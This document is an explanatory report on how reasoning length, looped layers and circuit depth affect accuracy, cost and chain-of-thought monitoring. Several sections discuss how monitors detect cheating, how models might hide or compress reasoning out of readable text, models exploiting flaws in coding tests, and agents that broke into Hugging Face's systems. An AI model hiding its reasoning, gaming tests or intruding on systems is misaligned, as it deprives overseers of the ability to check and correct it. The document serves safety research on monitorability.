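Written reasoning often helps a great deal, as it did for Yang and colleagues' coding model, but the benefit doesn't keep growing with length. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that performance often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models tend to write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

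Nohara and colleagues tested this by training many versions of three small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The versions differed in the type and strength of their length penalty, so they wrote different amounts. On four maths tests and two coding tests, accuracy usually rose with average length up to a peak, then flattened or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The best version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

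The 24.7% is the best result from several settings on a test with only 30 problems, so it probably overstates the advantage of a penalty. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, since the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version, or slightly better. But the pattern appeared with several penalty methods and in both maths and coding, so it's unlikely to depend on one formula.

The researchers also worked out why accuracy falls. They asked each model the same question many times and grouped the answers. As average length increased, the most common answer was correct on more problems. But a larger share of individual answers differed from the most common one:

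leakage = average over all problems of (1 − share of answers that match the most common one)

Accuracy on a single attempt falls when this scatter grows faster than the most common answer improves. The best cap therefore depends on how many attempts the user runs. For a single attempt, the cap should be near the length at which single-attempt accuracy peaks. Users who take the majority answer from many attempts may gain from a higher cap.

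Other studies compared long and short attempts by the same model. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled several answers to each question. On maths tests, picking the answer with the shortest reasoning raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over a random pick. Across all the tests, picking the one with the longest reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points. The largest gap in accuracy between picking the shortest and picking the longest was 34.5 points.

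These figures support starting several attempts at once and taking the first to finish. They don't show that a tighter cap would raise accuracy by the same amount. An attempt may be long because the model made an early mistake, and stopping it sooner wouldn't make its answer correct.

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) found no clear relationship between reasoning length and accuracy across fields of mathematics in four models, though longer reasoning often coincided with lower accuracy. This is weaker evidence against long reasoning, because harder fields may produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Comparing attempts at the same question avoids this problem.

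Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models or from models from 2025. It shows that a peak can exist, but a peak at 6,600 tokens in a 4-billion-parameter model does not indicate where a frontier model peaks. DeepSeek evidently expects some problems to benefit from much more reasoning, since it tested Think Max with a window 48 times as large as the one for Non-think.

### Spending tokens according to difficulty

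As with loop counts, a single cap can't suit every problem. One remedy is to make the length penalty depend on how often the model succeeds. Nohara and colleagues tested a method called ALP, which uses this reward:

reward = correct − β × length × max(p, 1/G)

The term "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. G is the number of attempts at the problem, p is the share of them that succeed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model makes eight attempts and β is set so that the penalty for 10,000 tokens is 0.2 on a problem it always solves, the penalty for the same 10,000 tokens is only 0.025 on a problem it solves once. The model therefore learns to be brief mainly on problems it solves reliably.

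Another remedy, which needs no penalty, is to give the model several problems at once with a single token budget for all of them. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) uses, for example, 5,120 tokens for three problems. The model can divide the tokens as it likes, but if it writes too much on an easy problem, it may run out before the last one. According to the paper, the model learns to match its reasoning to each problem's difficulty without difficulty labels.

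*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) expresses the incentive as a formula. Take a concise attempt that completes more of the N problems than a verbose one, and assume that both do equally well on the problems they both complete. The concise attempt's expected advantage is

advantage = (sum of the chances of success on the additional problems) / N

If the concise attempt completes a third problem out of three and has a 60% chance of getting it right, its advantage is 0.2. A shared budget discourages reasoning only when it leaves too few tokens for another problem, whereas a penalty on every token would also discourage reasoning that improves the answer. The weak point is the assumption that concise and longer attempts are equally likely to be right, since choosing a cap is difficult because shorter reasoning may lower that chance.

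*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the model to write more when it fails. The target length for each problem is the length of the original model's response plus a fixed number of tokens. A wrong answer shorter than the target loses reward in proportion to the shortfall, while length doesn't affect the reward for correct answers. However, a model could avoid the penalty by padding its failed attempts.

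Developers can also train a model to recognise when to stop, much as a halting rule does in a looped model. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes early experiments with examples of overlong reasoning that the team had cut short. Training on all the text in these examples may teach the model to reason even longer, because it picks up openings such as "Alternatively, ..." that lead to more reasoning. The team therefore tried training only on the marker that ends the reasoning, not on the text before it. The team said it did not fully understand the effect.

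### What another doubling of the budget is worth

Even if we know exactly how accuracy changes with reasoning length, someone has to decide how much an improvement is worth. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, always uses its full token budget, and gains less accuracy each time that budget doubles.

| Token budget | Accuracy | Cost per question | Extra cost of the doubling | Accuracy gained | Value of a right answer at which the doubling breaks even |
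|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70% | $0.04 | – | – | – |
| 8,000 | 78% | $0.08 | $0.04 | 8 points | $0.50 |
| 16,000 | 82% | $0.16 | $0.08 | 4 points | $2 |
| 32,000 | 84% | $0.32 | $0.16 | 2 points | $8 |

Doubling the token budget is worthwhile if the gain in accuracy multiplied by the value of a right answer exceeds the extra cost. The last doubling costs $0.16 per question and produces two more right answers per hundred questions, so each additional right answer costs $8. The best of these budgets is 8,000 tokens if a right answer is worth $1, 16,000 if it is worth $5, and 32,000 if it is worth $100. The best cap therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

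The best token budget can be higher when wrong answers do damage. If a right answer is worth $1 but a wrong one does $5 of damage, turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth $6, and the best budget rises from 8,000 tokens to 16,000.

A higher cap is also easier to justify when the model stops by itself, because it adds no cost on questions where the model finishes early. If only a quarter of questions use the extra tokens between 16,000 and 32,000, the average extra cost falls to $0.04 per question, and the last doubling breaks even when a right answer is worth $2 instead of $8. But if accuracy falls beyond a certain length, raising the cap past that length is not justified, however valuable a right answer is.

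A developer could also spend the same money on several shorter attempts. One attempt at 32,000 tokens costs as much as four at 8,000, and the table can't show which is better. To find out, the developer would need to measure how often the majority answer is right at each length, as Nohara and colleagues did.

Developers and customers usually each have only part of the information needed to choose a limit. A developer can measure the accuracy curve on its own tests but doesn't know what each customer's answers are worth, and a customer who does know rarely has an accuracy curve for the task.

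### What a tighter cap costs a monitor

The example includes only the value of the answer, but written reasoning also lets an observer check what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes a way to measure this benefit. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. The monitor in these tests is another language model.

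The suite contains 13 evaluations, with 24 environments in total, and uses three kinds of test. In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, researchers can independently establish what the model did, such as whether it exploited a flaw in a coding test, and compare this with the monitor's prediction.

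The metric, called g-mean², is a product of two rates, which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, write as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags each case with 50% probability scores 0.25 on average.

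OpenAI found that models became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. A lower effort setting therefore tends to give the monitor less useful evidence. OpenAI also says that limiting reasoning length during training could reduce monitorability, because it can push a model to write down less of its thinking.

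OpenAI later found a flaw in the original analysis. The intervention tests compare how often a behaviour occurs with and without the change to the input, and researchers keep only the cases where the change seems to have had an effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that even if the change had no effect, about half the cases would appear to show one by chance. The team now uses one part of the data to select cases and the rest to score them. The correction showed that an apparent drop in monitorability on one test, late in a training run, was unreliable.

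OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which uses the corrected method, again reports that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests, and two evaluations accounted for the decline. After reading individual cases, OpenAI attributed much of it to disagreements between the monitor and the program that graded the answers. The model's reasoning was also much shorter in both evaluations, which could have left the monitor with less evidence, so the decline is hard to interpret. OpenAI is leaving both evaluations out of future system cards until it has improved them.

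Shorter reasoning can still contain everything a monitor needs. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a step the monitor can follow the work without. A cap that removes repetition may therefore have little effect on monitoring, while one that removes the model's reasons for acting may make monitoring much harder. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose two measures that could help a developer distinguish these cases. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A developer could measure coverage at several caps and look for the point where it starts to fall. The researchers warn that these measures describe a model's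 default behaviour and can't replace tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

Raising the limit on rollouts in training may have the opposite effect. Xiong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, with maximum lengths of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens. Average g-mean² fell from 0.36 at the lowest limit to 0.34 and then 0.29 at the highest, although task performance improved slightly. On coding questions, g-mean² fell from 0.47 to 0.30. The researchers suggest that a higher training limit encourages rambling, redundant reasoning that is harder to monitor. The model is small and was trained on one kind of data, and by the formula above, an average of 0.29 is barely better than chance. Still, a developer can't assume that a higher training limit will help a monitor just because longer reasoning in use does.

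OpenAI also compared smaller models that reason at length with larger ones that reason briefly. It trained a family of models whose pre-training compute differed by up to about 100 times, gave them the same reinforcement learning tasks, and tested each at many levels of effort. In general, a developer could replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort that was nearly as capable and easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

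OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower capability that result from this choice a monitorability tax. Suppose the smaller model costs $0.05 more per question and is one percentage point less accurate, and a right answer is worth $2. The tax is then $0.07 per question. No one has an equally simple way to calculate what easier monitoring is worth. The experiment is also limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, one model departed noticeably from the trend, and the comparison ignores the longer wait for an answer.

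A developer can recover some of the lost evidence after a short answer by asking follow-up questions. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This improved monitoring, especially at low effort, and the new reasoning was more revealing than the replies. An operator could therefore keep a low limit for routine requests and request further reasoning only in suspicious cases, though OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

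Long reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model can't easily disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on CoT controllability, or how far a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. The researchers tested 13 models on a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, each an ordinary test problem with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The frontier models complied 0.1% to 15.4% of the time, and often kept failing even after writing in their reasoning that they had broken the instruction.

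Models had less control over their chains of thought when they reasoned for longer. Control also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small open model, and was somewhat higher in larger models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control only 0.3% of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long. A tight cap could therefore make it easier for a model to disguise its reasoning, as well as leave the monitor less to read.

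Part of this effect may arise because a model that has to avoid a word for 10,000 characters has more chances to slip than one that has to avoid it for 500. The same would apply to a model trying to hide a plan throughout a long text, but such a model might need to hide only a few sentences. The study measures how well models obey users' instructions, and a model with its own reasons to evade a monitor might behave differently. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

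## Measuring the reasoning that leaves no readable text

A monitor can read a model's chain of thought (CoT), but not the computation between one token and the next. A token limit does not restrict this hidden computation. A limit on loops does, but it is hard to compare across models because one model's loop may contain two layers and another's sixty. Researchers have proposed two measures that would make models comparable. Opaque serial depth is the number of sequential computation steps a model can perform between one readable result and the next. The no-CoT time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model solves with 50% success without writing any reasoning.

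### Counting steps with circuits

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases its measure of depth on circuit depth, an idea from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. This avoids two problems with counting layers, the obvious approach. Designers don't agree on what a layer is, so a normalisation step might or might not count as one, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a simple linear layer.

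A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that carry numbers from one to the next. In this version, a gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so gates that can work at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two. Adding n numbers this way has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

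Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons each and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the results (two steps) and applies a function (one step). The output takes one step to multiply and two to add, so the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

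Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is that of the shallowest one:

depth of a network = minimum, over all allowed circuits, of the length of the longest path

Allowed circuits can't be too large, because otherwise a circuit could look up every answer in an enormous table, and almost any computation would seem shallow. Nobody can find the true minimum depth for a real model, but any allowed circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. All published depths for language models are upper bounds of this kind.

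The researchers mark some points in the circuit as readable and define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path with no readable point between its ends. In an ordinary language model, every token is readable, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass at the maximum context length. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning greatly increases the computation's total depth but doesn't change its opaque depth.

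The measure matters for safety because some problems need more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. Under widely believed conjectures, planning a series of actions with uncertain results is one of these problems. A model with little opaque depth should therefore have to do long planning in its chain of thought. But these results only describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they can't be used to work out how much planning fits into, say, 10,000 steps.

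### The depth of real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated the depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, by hand and with a program that adds up the depth of each operation in a model's code.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
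| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Depth is roughly proportional to the number of layers, with 173 to 188 steps per layer in the hand calculations. Context length has little effect on depth. For the smallest model, the depth is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the context adds eight steps.

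The program takes seconds, while a hand calculation can take hours, but the program overestimates depth by about 28% because it misses shortcuts. For example, it may count the addition of a constant as a separate step when a circuit could include it in an earlier sum. A cap written in this unit would have to specify the method of calculation, since Gemma 3 27B would be within a limit of 12,000 if its depth were calculated by hand but over it if the program were used.

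The team also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of weights. The model uses 11.4 billion parameters per token and has a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth. The comparison is weak because the mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers and they calculated its depth for 512 tokens instead of the maximum context.

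Later figures point the other way. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the program on the Gemma 4 family at a context of 256,000 tokens. The program gave a depth of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter model without experts. The effect of experts on depth evidently depends on the rest of the design, or on how well the program handles it.

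### How other designs change the depth

Opaque depth differs much less among ordinary transformers than between them and models that can pass vectors from one token to the next without turning them into text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how opaque depth grows in several designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors, and the formulas leave out constant factors.

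| Design | What passes along without becoming text | Growth of opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Vectors within one forward pass | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A running state, from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous chain of thought | The final vector, which goes back in at the bottom | L × reasoning steps × (log T + log D) |
| Opaque memory that lasts between requests | Stored vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

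In a continuous chain of thought, the model reasons by feeding its last vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. If it does this 1,000 times, its opaque depth is about 1,000 times that of a single pass. By comparison, running two to four loops per token increases opaque depth only modestly.

### Deciding what counts as readable

The depth of an unusual model can depend almost entirely on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, as in OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. The other is to check whether training made the model imitate human text at that point. If it did, and other training pressures were weak, the information there is probably understandable.

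DiffusionGemma's opaque depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. This Google model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens. Engels and colleagues calculated an opaque depth of 608,016 if nothing between revisions is readable, which is 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the tokens and vectors are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The higher figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that figure to about a third.

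To find out which figure was more appropriate, the researchers restricted each vector to a blend of the eight most likely tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science. It also did as well when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, and most of those tokens matched or resembled a word at or near the same place in the final text. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

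This is good evidence that the vectors in DiffusionGemma carry little hidden reasoning. But the model's design pushes its vectors towards the meanings of ordinary tokens, and the researchers warn that extensive reinforcement learning could make a similar model's vectors much harder to understand. Even readable snapshots may not explain the reasoning. If one revision gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, an observer can see that the answer changed but not why.

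### NLS depth

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed a version of opaque serial depth in September 2026 that depends less on such judgements. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call it NLS depth. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, by imitating it in pre-training. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
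- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with assigned meanings, such as the marker for the end of a text.
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.

Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not send corrections backwards through the token the way backpropagation sends them through layers. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this requirement because choosing a token interrupts backpropagation.

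The conditions rule out continuous chains of thought. They also rule out reasoning in newly invented tokens that have no connection to human language, even though software handles such tokens as text. Redwood is stricter about blends of several tokens than Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind, who think such blends should count as readable. It also gives DiffusionGemma a high depth, because pre-training did not give the vectors between revisions a clear link to material that humans can understand. Redwood thinks it was worthwhile for Engels and colleagues to try to interpret these vectors, but predicts that such methods will become less effective as models grow.

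In Redwood's circuits, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can do several simple operations. This brings the depth of Gemma 3 1B down to 1,954, compared with 4,490 in the DeepMind team's hand calculation. Both are valid upper bounds under their own rules, so a limit set in one unit can't be compared directly with a depth measured in the other. For models with secret designs, Redwood suggests reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both measured by the same method.

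For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the hidden dimension, or the length of the vector that passes between layers, S is the context length in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The formula is a simplified form of a more general one:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (3⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 8)

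Each logarithm is the depth of a sum the layer computes. Three of the sums run over the hidden dimension, d. The others run over h (the size of one attention unit), m (the width of the feed-forward step) and S. The sum over S is there because attention adds up information from all earlier tokens. In a typical model, h is about 128, so log₂ h is about 7, and m is four times d, so log₂ m is log₂ d + 2. The constant in the simpler formula is therefore 7 + 2 + 8 = 17.

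### The NLS depth of a looped model

Suppose the invented 100-layer model from the first section has a hidden dimension of 16,384 (2¹⁴) and a context of 1,048,576 tokens (2²⁰). Each layer then has a depth of (4 × 14) + 20 + 17 = 93. When the middle 60 layers repeat, each repetition adds as much depth as 60 distinct layers would.

| Loop count | Layer runs per token | NLS depth | Relative to one loop |
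|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,300 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 160 | 14,880 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 220 | 20,460 | 2.2 |

According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in a chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000. The invented model stays below that figure with two loops and exceeds it with three. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole context, but frontier models save compute by attending to only part of it. If every layer of the invented model attended to just 512 tokens, the model's depth would be 82 instead of 93, and three loops would still put it above 17,000, at 18,040.

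The same arithmetic can be used to convert a depth limit into a loop limit. At 93 steps per layer, a limit of 17,000 steps allows 182 layer runs. The 40 layers that run once leave 142 runs for the 60 repeated layers, which is enough for two loops but not three.

Without looping, depth grows slowly. In open models, Redwood finds that depth rises roughly with the fourth root of active parameters (those a model uses for each token). A well-known scaling law implies that parameters should rise with the square root of training compute, so depth should rise with the eighth root of compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, a year and double every three to four years. Running the invented model with three loops would add as much depth as about four years of this growth.

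Redwood's rule for looped models is to multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops. The result may be too low for models that save memory by overwriting each loop's cache entries, as Koi-4B can. When such a model starts the first loop for a new token, it reads the entries that the last loop left for earlier tokens. In Koi-4B, an opaque path can then run through all three loops for one token, cross to the first loop for the next token and continue through the loops again.

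In the invented model, each new token could extend that path by two loops, or 120 layer runs. After 1,000 tokens, the path would include about 120,000 layer runs instead of 220. The circuit definition counts this path towards the depth even if the model doesn't learn to reason along it, so anyone setting a depth limit for a looped model needs to know how the model handles its cache as well as its loop count.

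### What depth fails to capture

Circuit depth counts every step equally, however little it does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in DeepSeek's technical report, has much more depth per layer than most transformers because each of its 61 layers performs two repeated normalisations. Each normalisation adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200 across all layers. These steps can't contribute to dangerous reasoning, because each normalisation handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Redwood calls counting them equally a flaw in its definition.

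Without these steps, the longest path is 25% shorter. The drop is less than 12,200 steps, so the model must have another long path that avoids many of them. Redwood suggests a company could justify leaving out such steps by disclosing how little computation they involve. This would bring back some of the judgement the measure was meant to avoid.

Kimi-K3, another open model, is harder to assess. Some of its layers carry a running state from token to token instead of using ordinary attention, which increases the model's depth. Redwood thinks this makes the model somewhat harder to monitor, but probably less so than if the same depth came from more layers. Two models with equal NLS depth may therefore have different capacities for hidden reasoning.

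Ordinary post-training doesn't affect NLS depth. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable because of how the model first learned them. Depth also stays the same if a length penalty teaches the model to do several steps of reasoning in one forward pass. A developer could therefore make a model much harder to monitor, by the means described in the previous section, without changing its depth. Redwood accepts this because it wants developers to be able to calculate the measure before training.

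The measure is also not very informative about groups of models. Several agents that exchange text have no more NLS depth than one of them alone. If agents that already have great opaque depth start exchanging vectors instead of text, their depth may hardly change, even though much more computation is hidden. To capture this, Redwood proposes a second measure, the most computation that a connected group can do without passing through readable text.

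### How much a model can do without writing

A different approach is to stop a model from writing its reasoning and see what it can still do. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise a large test of this kind from June 2026. They and their colleagues describe it in full in *Think Fast*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions. The subjects included maths, coding, factual knowledge and safety-related tasks, such as hiding messages in text. Instructions and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in text before they answered.

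The method comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it should succeed half the time. To find it, the researchers fit a curve that relates a model's success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

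where t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon and k is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 50%. The horizon isn't a strict limit. If H were three minutes and k were 1, the model would still solve about 9% of tasks that take a person half an hour, and would fail about 10% of those that take 20 seconds.

Ward and colleagues obtained the human times in three ways. Some benchmarks came with measured times. For others, they ran small trials in which people could use a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it to estimate the time.

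They also measured difficulty without relying on how long people take. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions it never solved. This could have removed questions that other models can solve without reasoning, but they found such cases were rare.

Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. Its token horizon was about 1,500, meaning that it solved half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about that many reasoning tokens. Since 2019, the time horizon has doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691), and the token horizon has doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). METR found that the time horizon for software tasks with a chain of thought doubled every 182 days. The trends with and without a chain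 of thought separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

If the trend continued, the no-CoT horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or to recognise a test, but probably not enough for complex plans to gain power. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the study, has done considerably better than GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought.

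### How reliable the time horizon is

The three-minute estimate for GPT-5.5 is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 50 seconds to about an hour. The yearly doubling is more robust, since the estimate changed little when the researchers removed any one model or added tasks with longer answers. When they used only questions with measured human times, the estimated doubling time was 349 days, but the interval ran from 166 to 1,883 days. The narrower interval in the main result therefore depends partly on Claude's estimates of how long people take.

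Also, few of the short-answer questions behind the main result take people more than half an hour, so the suite can't measure a horizon of that length well. Testing whether models reach a 25-minute horizon by 2030 will require harder questions.

Some of the questions test factual recall, and a model that knows more will score higher on those without reasoning any better, which would make hidden reasoning look greater than it is. Other problems would make it look smaller. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so the test may not bring out their full ability. A model might also hide reasoning in text that looks innocent, which the test doesn't measure. Ward and colleagues therefore describe their result as a lower bound on how much a model could reason out of sight. They don't claim that current models hide their reasoning.

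### What a longer horizon requires

The full paper also relates the time horizon to model size, using 35 models with public weights. A doubling of the horizon goes with about 1.3 times as many layers. A model with 1.3 times the depth would typically have nearly three times as many active parameters and about eight times the training compute, based on a rough estimate from Redwood's separate trend.

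These numbers don't measure the effect of adding 30% more layers and changing nothing else. Larger models have more layers, more parameters and more training, and any of these could have lengthened the time horizon. A developer therefore can't use the coefficient on its own to convert a time horizon into a permitted loop count.

Looping makes the conversion even less certain, because it adds depth but no weights. Circuit depth counts a repeated layer the same as a new one, and Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues found that the two were almost equally good on synthetic reasoning problems such as addition. On predicting text, Schwethelm and colleagues found that two loops were worth only about 1.38 distinct blocks. The no-CoT tests mix reasoning with knowledge, so the value of a loop on them probably lies between these results.

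### Which measure suits a limit

Only depth can be measured before training. A team considering a third loop can calculate from the design that it would raise NLS depth from 14,880 to 20,460, and can reject the design before spending anything on it. The calculation also doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so a model can't lower its depth by deliberately doing badly on a test.

The time horizon can show how hard a problem a model can solve with its depth. Two models with identical designs have the same NLS depth, but the better-trained one may solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning. A time-horizon test can detect that difference, and it can also detect when a length penalty has pushed reasoning out of the text. A limit on depth alone would allow both changes.

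Measuring ability is also difficult because the result depends on how hard the testers try to bring it out. Redwood Research points out that extensive training for the test might give a model abilities it didn't have before, while too little might miss abilities it conceals. By the time anyone has a result, the developer has already paid for the training and has a reason to use the model.

Some looped models could help connect the two measures. Koi-4B can run one to four loops with the same weights, so its developers could measure its no-CoT horizon at each loop count. Any difference would come from the loops, not from more parameters or training. The results would show how much hidden ability changes with depth in that model, though the relationship might well be different in a larger one.

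## The depth limit OpenAI stated for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, also called looped layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted the next day, says The Information compared OpenAI's approach to that of Geiping and colleagues. The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's chain of thought legible.

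The news alarmed many safety researchers. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, calling the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

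A few hours after the article appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph maps the operations a model performs and how they depend on one another. Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that he co-wrote the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

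Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI tested it at length before releasing the model on 3 September. Some coverage made the change sound larger than it was. Kahn, for example, wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the OpenAI website, that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought "is progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons, none of which was looping. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

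### What OpenAI said and what others inferred

OpenAI has not officially confirmed that Astra loops its layers. Raschka thinks it very likely, but notes that Pachocki's sentence would also be true of an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how far it used the looped design, which comes close to confirming it.

The loop count is also a guess. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four, on the assumption that a single pass through Astra's layers is shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. If a single pass is as deep as GPT-4 and the whole stack repeats, the limit is two loops. If it is half as deep, the limit is four. But Astra may repeat only some of its layers, and then the limit becomes

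p × (1 − s + s × r) ≤ 2

where p is the depth of a single pass relative to GPT-4, s is the share of layers that repeat and r is the loop count.

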